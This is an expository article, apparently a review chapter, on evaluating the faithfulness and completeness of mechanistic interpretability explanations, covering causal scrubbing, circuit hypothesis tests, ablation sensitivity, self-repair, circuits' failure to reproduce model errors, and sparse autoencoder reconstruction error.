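"Loss" is the standard measure of how bad a model's predictions are. Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered,

(*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_model),

where *L*_random is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

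Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that three heads carry the answer, with two checking that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it included details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

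The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest partly because it allowed the most swaps, with up to 51 different inputs contributing to a single run. A vague hypothesis allows few swaps, so the test is less likely to lower its score. In the extreme case, the hypothesis that "the model somehow computes the answer" allows no swaps that could hurt performance, so it scores 100%. A score of 72% for a detailed explanation may therefore be more impressive than 88% for a vaguer one.

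The researchers also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" and then sees "A" again predicts "B". In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of performance. They raised the figure to 86% by allowing information to take additional routes, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Nobody has established how high a score should be. In a comment some months later, one of the researchers wrote that they were confused about what the numbers mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a score of 50% could mean that it has many small gaps or that it is useless in practice. The researcher also described the team's later results for the IOI circuit as mediocre.

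### How a false hypothesis can pass

A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if the data don't separate it from the true one. In every ordinary IOI sentence, the repeated name is also the name of the person giving something away. The test would therefore treat the same inputs as interchangeable, and give the same score, whether the hypothesis is that a component identifies the giver or that it identifies the repeated name.

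Redwood Research gives two further cases in which a hypothesis passes because it leaves something out. In one, the model has components that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply, as the negative name movers may do. If the heuristic works on every test input, these components only hurt performance. When a hypothesis ignores them, the test scrambles their activations, which improves performance and makes up for the hypothesis's other omissions.

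In the other case, the components' errors are correlated. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, always with the same sign. The total error is +2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis is that the components are unrelated, the test takes their activations from different inputs, and the errors cancel half the time. The average squared error falls to 2, so the scrubbed model does better than the real one.

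A hypothesis can even supply information that the model lacks. For example, a model might play a game in which it guesses a hidden digit, 0 or 1, that it can't work out. On easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses on easy rounds and says "don't know" on hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

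Under the false hypothesis that the model answers hard rounds correctly, the test replaces a hard-round input whose digit is 1 with any other input on which the model supposedly answers 1. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round on which the model happened to guess 1, so the model gets the hard round right. The average score rises to about 2.6 points, ten times the model's real score. A result this far above the intact model's would arouse suspicion, but a smaller gain could hide a loss elsewhere.

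Redwood Research suggests fixing this by letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. If a hypothesis ignored the negative name movers, the opponent would put them back and the score would fall. This would turn a single test into a search for counterexamples, much like Wang and colleagues' search for sets of heads that show a circuit is incomplete.

### Testing each step

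Causal scrubbing swaps activations throughout the model but measures only the final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation should also match the model at every intermediate step. It divides the model and the explanation into the same number of steps, and uses one function to translate activations into the explanation's terms and another to translate back. An explanation must pass four tests at each step.

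| | Internal state | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| **All steps so far** | Run the explanation from the start. Does its state match the model's translated activations? | Let the model continue from the explanation's state. Is its answer unchanged? |
| **This step only** | Start from the model's own previous state and run one step of the explanation. Does the result match? | Replace only this step of the model. Is its answer unchanged? |

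The error rate ε is the share of inputs on which the answer is no. Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on up to 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all ten conditions, such as "*x*₀ is true or *x*₂ is false". According to their explanation, the first layer sorts the input into conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the 32 possible assignments, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

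The paper compares two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple description, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the conditions. The detailed description uses decision trees, which can also capture cases where an assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives upper confidence limits for the error rates.

| Description of the neurons | Error about the internal state | Error about the final answer |
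|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description is clearly a worse account of what the neurons do, but a researcher who tested only the output would have chosen it. One active neuron is enough for a "yes", so a description can be wrong about several neurons without changing the answer.

Tests of internal states can also mislead because researchers have to decide when two states count as the same. For the first layer, the match was perfect if the order of the two parts of a condition was ignored, but the error was 85% if order counted. Palumbo and colleagues had a good reason to ignore the order, since the second layer's behaviour hardly depends on it.

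In their other example, the modular addition model mentioned earlier, the result depended on how they defined two states as the same. The explanation's second step matched perfectly when states counted as the same if they had the same effect on the output, but it failed on every input when they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that defining sameness by later effects limits how much the internal tests can reveal. That definition makes the test of the internal state more like another test of the output.

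### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* makes this objection to the IOI score (which it quotes as 0.2, where the first version of the IOI paper has 0.46) and replaces the single number with formal tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: across prompts, the circuit should outscore the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. The paper allows a deviation of 10 percentage points from an even split.
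- Independence: after researchers knock out the circuit, what is left of the model should perform in a way that is statistically unrelated to the intact model's performance. Otherwise some of the relevant information remains.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

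The paper applied these tests to four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. The IOI circuit failed all three. So did the Greater-Than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed only minimality, and an induction circuit passed minimality and independence. The two circuits that passed minimality are both small and come from toy models.

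The failures on minimality are easy to interpret. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, without much effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had also tested minimality, but in terms of heads. For each head *v*, they looked for a set *K* of other heads such that

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

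was large, and found that every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original lead. The two results are compatible, since a head can be necessary even if some of its connections aren't. But 1% is a low bar, and Wang and colleagues could choose a favourable *K* for each head.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model, not by how much, so failing it doesn't show that a circuit is a bad approximation. A circuit that scored a hundredth of a logit below the model on every prompt would fail. The test can also miss large errors, since it would pass a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

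The published circuits did well on the paper's more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

### The score depends on the ablation

In the same paper's tests of IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This makes little sense as a fact about the circuits. It happened when the researchers took replacement activations from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that damage from a knockout can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

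*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores change with the ablation method. The way a test is run also affects scores for explanations other than circuits. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping internal values between two images, in both the original and the simplified network. One simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%, and both measurements are accurate.

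Changing the ablation might change how circuits rank against each other. This would be more serious than raising or lowering all the scores together, because researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits if the ranking stayed the same.

### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a faithfulness score can favour the worse of two circuits. It compared only circuits of the same size, because a smaller circuit would naturally preserve less of the model's behaviour.

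For each circuit *S* they computed a faithfulness score *F*(*S*), the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model, on 100 prompts. They then measured *Q*(*S*), the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model, on 100 other prompts. (For Greater-Than, *Q* is the share of answers that give a later year.) If *B* is the better circuit by this yardstick and *W* the worse, the score misranks the pair when

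*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*).

They varied the ablation method behind *F* but always used resample ablation for *Q*.

They started by building circuits without a search method. They took known circuits for 14 tasks and replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each with components from outside the circuit. The circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, came from trained language models. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain known mechanisms.

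When *F* also used resample ablation, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the language models, depending on the task. For Greater-Than the rate was 4.4%, but it rose to 53.4% when *F* used zero ablation, slightly worse than choosing at random. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit it preferred had a *Q* 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when one of the two circuits was the original IOI circuit, misranking 3.9% of pairs compared with 33.9%.

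Geng and colleagues then ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that the same method had found. In the language models, with resample ablation for both measures, the results were:

| Search method | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in *Q* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 |
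| EAP-IG | Does the same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | Patches connections and prunes unimportant ones | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 |

Changing the metric didn't help much. Across all four methods combined, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4%, and probability difference 17.6%.

Geng and colleagues blame "context distortion". Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so they compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement values rather than because it does what the model does.

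To test this, they selected 100 pairs that differed in *Q* by at least half a point and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections of signals per pair. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

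### What the yardstick measures

Geng and colleagues call a circuit "worse" if it agrees less with the model under resample ablation, so *Q* also depends on an ablation method. When *F* uses zero ablation, a misranking is therefore a disagreement between the two methods. Someone who trusted zero ablation could treat it as the standard and attribute the same disagreements to flaws in resample ablation.

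One way to settle this is to use the InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known. The table pairs each model's known mechanism with an altered copy of the same size and gives the range across the ten models.

| Ablation used for *F* | Pairs misranked | Largest average loss in *Q* (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0–9.3% | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0–15.6% | 2.3 |
| Zero | 0–77.2% | 61.3 |

In some models, zero ablation usually made the mistake of ranking altered copies above the mechanism that the model was trained to contain, including copies that got most answers wrong. Resample ablation seldom made this mistake, and when it did, the two circuits were almost equally good. It was less reliable when both circuits in a pair were altered. In one model, it misranked 4.5% of those pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 11.6 points.

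The 13.2% to 24.4% for discovered circuits needs a different explanation, since *F* and *Q* both used resample ablation there, but with different prompts and metrics. KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while *Q* depends only on the top answer, so the two can reasonably disagree. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 41% and "John" 40%. One circuit gives them 40% and 41%, and another gives them 60% and 21%. The first nearly matches the model's probabilities but has a different top answer. The second has the right top answer but gives it far too high a probability. *F* ranks the first circuit higher and *Q* the second, and *F*'s ranking isn't obviously wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree but still count such cases as misrankings.

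Many of the differences in *Q* are also too small to be reliable. Each circuit was run three times on 100 prompts, with replacement activations from different prompts. On a task with one answer per prompt, an average loss of 0.87 to 1.96 points is about three to six answers out of 300. For a circuit that matches the model's answer 95% of the time, the standard error of *Q* is 1.3 to 2.2 points, depending on how independent the three runs are. Some of this error cancels when two circuits are tested on the same prompts, but a new set of prompts could still change the order of many pairs. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they calculated these rates.

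Chance can't explain all the misrankings. In the experiment with altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings found in the language models under resample ablation involved a loss of at least five points. So the problem exists even when both measures use the same ablation, but serious cases are much rarer than the headline rates suggest.

The 96 reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment covered only misranked pairs. Restoring signals brings both circuits closer to the full model, which may shrink the difference between their scores and make their ranking easy to reverse in either direction. If each random selection had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, 50 independent attempts would reverse more than 99% of rankings. Checking a reversal on other prompts shows that it is repeatable, but not that restoring signals tends to correct rankings. To show that, Geng and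 colleagues would have to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and find that it reverses far fewer of them.

The experiment shows that changing a minority of the replacement values can change which circuit scores higher, but not that the higher-scoring circuit is further from the model's real mechanism. Geng and colleagues express the same reservation about *Q*, since a circuit can match the model's answers without computing them in the same way.

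### What low and high scores justify

A low score means that the listed components don't reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model receives those particular replacement values. The list may be missing something, or the replacements may have disrupted components that belong on it. Researchers can tell which by repeating the test with other ablation methods and replacement prompts. If the score stays low, the components are probably not sufficient for the behaviour, though each could still contribute to it.

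A high score supports sufficiency, but only for the behaviour that the metric covers and under the ablation used. The IOI circuit scores 87%, for instance, yet fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. A high score supports the roles an explanation assigns to components only if the test depends on those roles, as causal scrubbing does. More data won't remove these limits. Asiaee estimated recovery on IOI to within half a percentage point, but notes that a precise estimate doesn't show that the metric captures the mechanism.

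A difference in scores between two circuits should be larger than the sampling error, and should hold under a different metric and ablation method, before it is used to choose between them. On IOI, the 13-head circuit scores 97% and the 26-head circuit scores 87%, but those scores come from one metric and one ablation method, so the difference isn't a good reason to prefer the smaller circuit.

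## Behaviour and activations left unexplained

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still leave some of the model's behaviour and activations unexplained. For example, the circuit and the model may disagree on some answers, and the named features may not account for all of the activations. How much this matters depends on what is left unexplained, which an average score doesn't show.

### Removing the same heads from model and circuit

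Wang and colleagues test completeness by knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then comparing the results. This test can reveal that an explanation includes only one of two identical parallel circuits. Knocking out that circuit reduces the correct answer's lead over the wrong one to zero in the explanation, but leaves it unchanged in the full model, which still has the other circuit.

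The 26-head IOI circuit failed this test only when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging set of heads, where the difference reached 3.09 logits. The 13-head version also failed with random heads and whole groups, but did about as badly as the 26-head version under the search. The extra 13 heads therefore fixed the failures that a researcher would think to check for, but not the worst ones. The sets the search found usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

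Some later papers use "completeness" for a simpler test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks whether the behaviour disappears as thoroughly as it would if everything were ablated. A perfect score is 0. The explanation that names one of two parallel circuits would score 1, because the behaviour survives intact. This is Wang and colleagues' test applied to a single set of heads, the whole circuit. It needs only one ablation, whereas the full test has millions of possible sets, but a circuit can pass it and still fail on a smaller set.

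*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why search methods tend to miss parallel paths. It treats the links between components as logic gates and finds that OR gates typically connect backup paths. An OR gate gives its output if either input works, so ablating one input at a time changes nothing and both look useless. Researchers can find these inputs by instead ablating everything and restoring one input at a time, since either one brings the output back. This reverse method has trouble with AND gates, which need both inputs, so the paper combines the two methods.

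### Self-repair

Knocking out the three name movers lowers the right name's lead by only 5%, so ablation alone would make the heads that write the answer seem almost irrelevant. The drop is small because when one component is ablated, later components change their output in a way that makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured where the lost contribution went. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the lead from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads at their usual outputs, so that the heads couldn't respond, the lead fell by another 0.57. Removing both sets of heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

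Self-repair isn't peculiar to IOI. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text, when they ablated one attention head at a time. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

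If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who measured only the drop in the logit would underestimate the head's direct effect by 60%.

Part of this repair needs no other component to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor *S* that grows with the size of the numbers in it. Removing a head usually makes the numbers smaller, which changes the factor to a lower value *S′* and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the effect as

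Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × Δdirect effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured. Scaling doesn't explain the IOI backups, however, because the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the scaling factor fixed.

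Another part comes from components that normally counteract the ablated head. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that erase some of what earlier heads write, so they erase less when a head is ablated. The negative name movers behave similarly, suppressing a name less once the name movers stop promoting it.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by a constant.

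### Finding the backups

A component that does nothing until another fails looks exactly like an irrelevant one in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this for any score that depends only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their remedy is to measure each component twice. If *S* is now the set of heads already known to matter, a candidate *u* gets the score

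(effect of ablating *u* after removing *S*) − (effect of ablating *u* in the intact model),

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output. An irrelevant head has little effect either time and scores near zero. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero. Only a head that becomes more important after the removal gets a high score.

With the name movers as *S*, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues then compared how a circuit without backups and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. These figures can't be compared with the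 3.09 above, because they concern one particular knockout rather than the worst one a search could find.

The method finds backups only for heads the researcher already knows to remove. It also worked less well outside the IOI name movers. In 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, the score agreed with a direct measure of repair more often than not, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

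### Are the backups already at work?

If the backup heads were idle in the intact model, an explanation of the intact model could leave them out and lose nothing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are active all along. They varied the signal in a key component gradually, on a scale λ that is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. A later component *r* then contributed approximately

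*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

to the right answer, where ownᵣ and γᵣ are constants.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.7. In the intact model the component contributes −0.2, so it pushes slightly against the right answer. When λ is 0, it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule throughout, but an experimenter who saw only these two points would think it had switched on to help. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A component that really switched on would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

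They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They examined 81 later components and found a reliable slope in 68. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 made the loss worse. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted a component's contribution at two others to within about 9% of its range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The two test values of λ lay between the fitted ones, so the predictions are good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence that the response is exactly a straight line.

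Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well, although their paper describes the backup heads as dormant. The heads contributed 0.57 before any removal, and their response grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the heads belong in an explanation of the intact model, but "backup" is a poor description of their role.

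*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that take over when that layer is damaged. The layer is responsible for the output on an ordinary run, and the other parts are responsible for preserving it after damage. An explanation can include both if it states which condition each claim is about.

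### The model's mistakes

Circuits can also fail to reproduce some of the full model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues divided IOI prompts into those that GPT-2 small answers correctly and those on which it prefers the wrong name. They checked how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The table shows the results under mean ablation. A score of 1 means the right name's average lead over the wrong one is the same as in the full model.

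| Circuit | Size | Score | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The EAP-IG circuit contains a fifth of the model's connections but fails to reproduce more than half of the model's errors. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits favour the right name by a larger average margin than the model does. A score based on that average can't penalise a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes, and may reward it.

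Zhang and colleagues then added heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit to try to reproduce the model's errors that it had missed. They selected 63 additions from 3,574 candidates, each a single head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.22% to 75.11%, and its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

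Overall agreement barely registers this change, because the model made only 225 errors on these prompts.

| | Correct answers matched (of 25,775) | Errors matched (of 225) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 25,605 | 32 | 98.6% |
| Circuit with added heads | 25,499 | 169 | 98.7% |
| A rule that always picks the right name | 25,775 | 0 | 99.1% |

The rule in the last row contains no information about GPT-2 small, yet it agrees with the model more often than either circuit. The model makes errors on 0.87% of prompts, so reproducing all of these errors instead of none would raise overall agreement by only 0.87 percentage points.

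The number of errors also depends on how researchers count them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of IOI prompts right, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% by comparing the two names, probably because the model can rank another word above both. If a fifth of the prompts counted as errors and the original circuit matched them at the same rate as before, its overall agreement would be about 82%, low enough to make the problem obvious.

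Adding almost any heads would have produced some of the improvement. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%, about a quarter of the gain. A simple bias towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20%. The added heads also raised the share of errors matched under resample ablation from 41% to 61%. But in a further sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point Zhang and colleagues had allowed when selecting the heads.

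### Where the mistakes come from

The added heads mostly change the information that reaches the heads already in the circuit. In one of the paper's examples, Sara and Courtney are at a hospital, and Courtney gives a bone to someone. GPT-2 small wrongly predicts Courtney as the recipient. According to Zhang and colleagues, the object being given affects what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then attend too strongly to the repeated name.

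They tested this on the 137 errors that the larger circuit had recovered. Feeding the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit's name movers was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of them. They also replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", and the circuit gave the right name on 107. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object influences the answer largely through these heads, though it's unclear why a bone has this effect.

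A second route starts with five heads in the first layer. They change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers less likely, and one of the negative name movers more likely, to retrieve it. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results do not refute the main roles that Wang and colleagues describe. The name movers still copy names, and the S-inhibition heads still influence which name they copy. But an account in which only the names and their positions determine the answer would be wrong, because the word "bone" can change it.

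### Was the circuit only meant to explain success?

Wang and colleagues could reply that they set out to explain only how GPT-2 small finds the right name, not why it makes mistakes. This is a fair defence of their original claim, but it doesn't cover the automated circuits in the table. All three search methods were designed to find circuits that match the model's full output, right or wrong, and the circuits they found failed to reproduce most of its errors.

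The defence also makes the explanation less useful. The errors occur on the same 15 templates as the successes, and prompts the model will get wrong have no obvious distinguishing feature. A researcher would have to run the model and check its answer to find out whether the explanation covers a new prompt. The explanation can describe how the model reached a correct answer, but it can't predict whether the model will give one, and it is of little use for understanding why the model failed.

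When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the examples used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

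A better objection is that a model's mistakes are often close calls, which any imperfect copy of the model will fail to reproduce reliably. If one name's logit is only 0.1 higher than another's, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin.

On the science questions, this removed some of the gaps. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections matched the model on 80.0% of all its correct answers, but on only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of its errors. That circuit is inaccurate on close calls and has no particular tendency to correct the model. On IOI, the gap remained for every circuit and ablation method. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of comparable errors, while the EAP-IG circuit matched 81.9%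 of those correct answers and 42.4% of the errors.

The evidence that circuits miss errors is strong for IOI but mixed elsewhere. On a Python documentation completion task, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% versus 65.6%). Zhang and Geng also led the study in which faithfulness scores misranked circuits, so these two criticisms of circuit evaluation come from overlapping teams.

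Explaining the remaining behaviour can require many more components. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), faithfulness on IOI levelled off at 85–90% in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, and getting close to 100% required a much larger circuit. An adversarially trained version of the model showed no such plateau. The size of the "IOI circuit" therefore depends partly on how much unexplained behaviour a researcher will accept.

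### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *h* with a reconstruction *ĥ*, and the reconstruction error, *h* − *ĥ*, is the part of *h* that *ĥ* misses. Researchers can measure the size of this error, usually as a share of the variation in the activations. They can also replace *h* with *ĥ* in the model and see how much worse the model's predictions become.

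The second measurement is usually given as a share of "loss recovered":

1 − (*L*_SAE − *L*_model) / (*L*_ablated − *L*_model),

where *L*_model is the intact model's loss, *L*_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and *L*_ablated is the loss when researchers ablate the activation entirely. The result depends heavily on the last of these. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.5 with the autoencoder.

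| Baseline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, with a loss of 13 | 1 − 0.5 / 10 | 95% |
| Mean ablation, with a loss of 8 | 1 − 0.5 / 5 | 90% |
| The model's own loss | 1 − 0.5 / 3 | 83% |

The autoencoder and the damage are the same in each row. Zero ablation makes the autoencoder look best because setting a whole layer's activations to zero nearly destroys the model's performance, and almost anything looks good by comparison. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), which uses the measure in the last row, warns against comparing such scores between papers without converting them.

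Another approach is to convert the increase in loss into training compute. Language models improve slowly and fairly predictably with more training compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.5 in the relevant range, then inserting the autoencoder makes the model in the example predict text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. An autoencoder that "recovers 95% of the loss" may therefore worsen predictions as much as a 90% cut in training compute would.

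In 2024, OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A circuit made of features needs autoencoders at many layers. Researchers have since reduced this increase in loss, for example by briefly fine-tuning the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions, or by adapting the language model to the autoencoder.

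The conversion gives a better sense of scale than loss recovered, but it doesn't mean that the features explain only 10% of GPT-4. Small errors in every activation could make all the model's predictions a little worse without removing any ability, while a smaller model with the same loss might lack whole abilities. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at which predictions get worse. The conversion also requires a reliable curve relating compute to loss, which is hard to obtain for many models.

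### The structure of the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) investigated what reconstruction errors consist of, using autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Random noise might largely cancel out in later layers, whereas a larger dictionary would help if the errors contained features that the autoencoder had failed to learn.

The paper splits the error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a nonlinear part that it can't, then trains a new autoencoder on each. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activations. The paper takes these results as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error.

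Larger dictionaries should shrink the part of the remainder that consists of missing features, but they may do little about the nonlinear part. That part could come from the autoencoder's design or from activations that aren't sums of separate features, and the experiments don't show which. The second possibility would be more serious, because it would count against the assumption behind the method as well as against one trained autoencoder.

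### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) show explicitly what their method leaves unexplained. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses a small number of active features to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs. They then replaced all the MLPs with it to get a "replacement model", whose steps are easier to read.

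The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. In the 18-layer case, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest predictions and didn't measure whether the replacement model would reproduce the original's mistakes.

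A replacement that gets half the answers wrong is a poor basis for explaining any one answer, so when Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add back the transcoder's exact errors on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version always gives the same output as the original model. They use it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The added errors appear in the graph as error nodes that influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what the errors represent or where they came from.

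The exact match is true by construction, so it isn't evidence for the graph. The evidence has to come from how much of the computation the features account for, which Ameisen and colleagues measure with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from prompt to output entirely through features. One representative graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors add up along a path. If they supply a fifth of the input at each step, only 64% of the influence is free of them after two steps, and 51% after three.

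Researchers prune graphs to make them readable, and the parts they remove add to what is left unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning at the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

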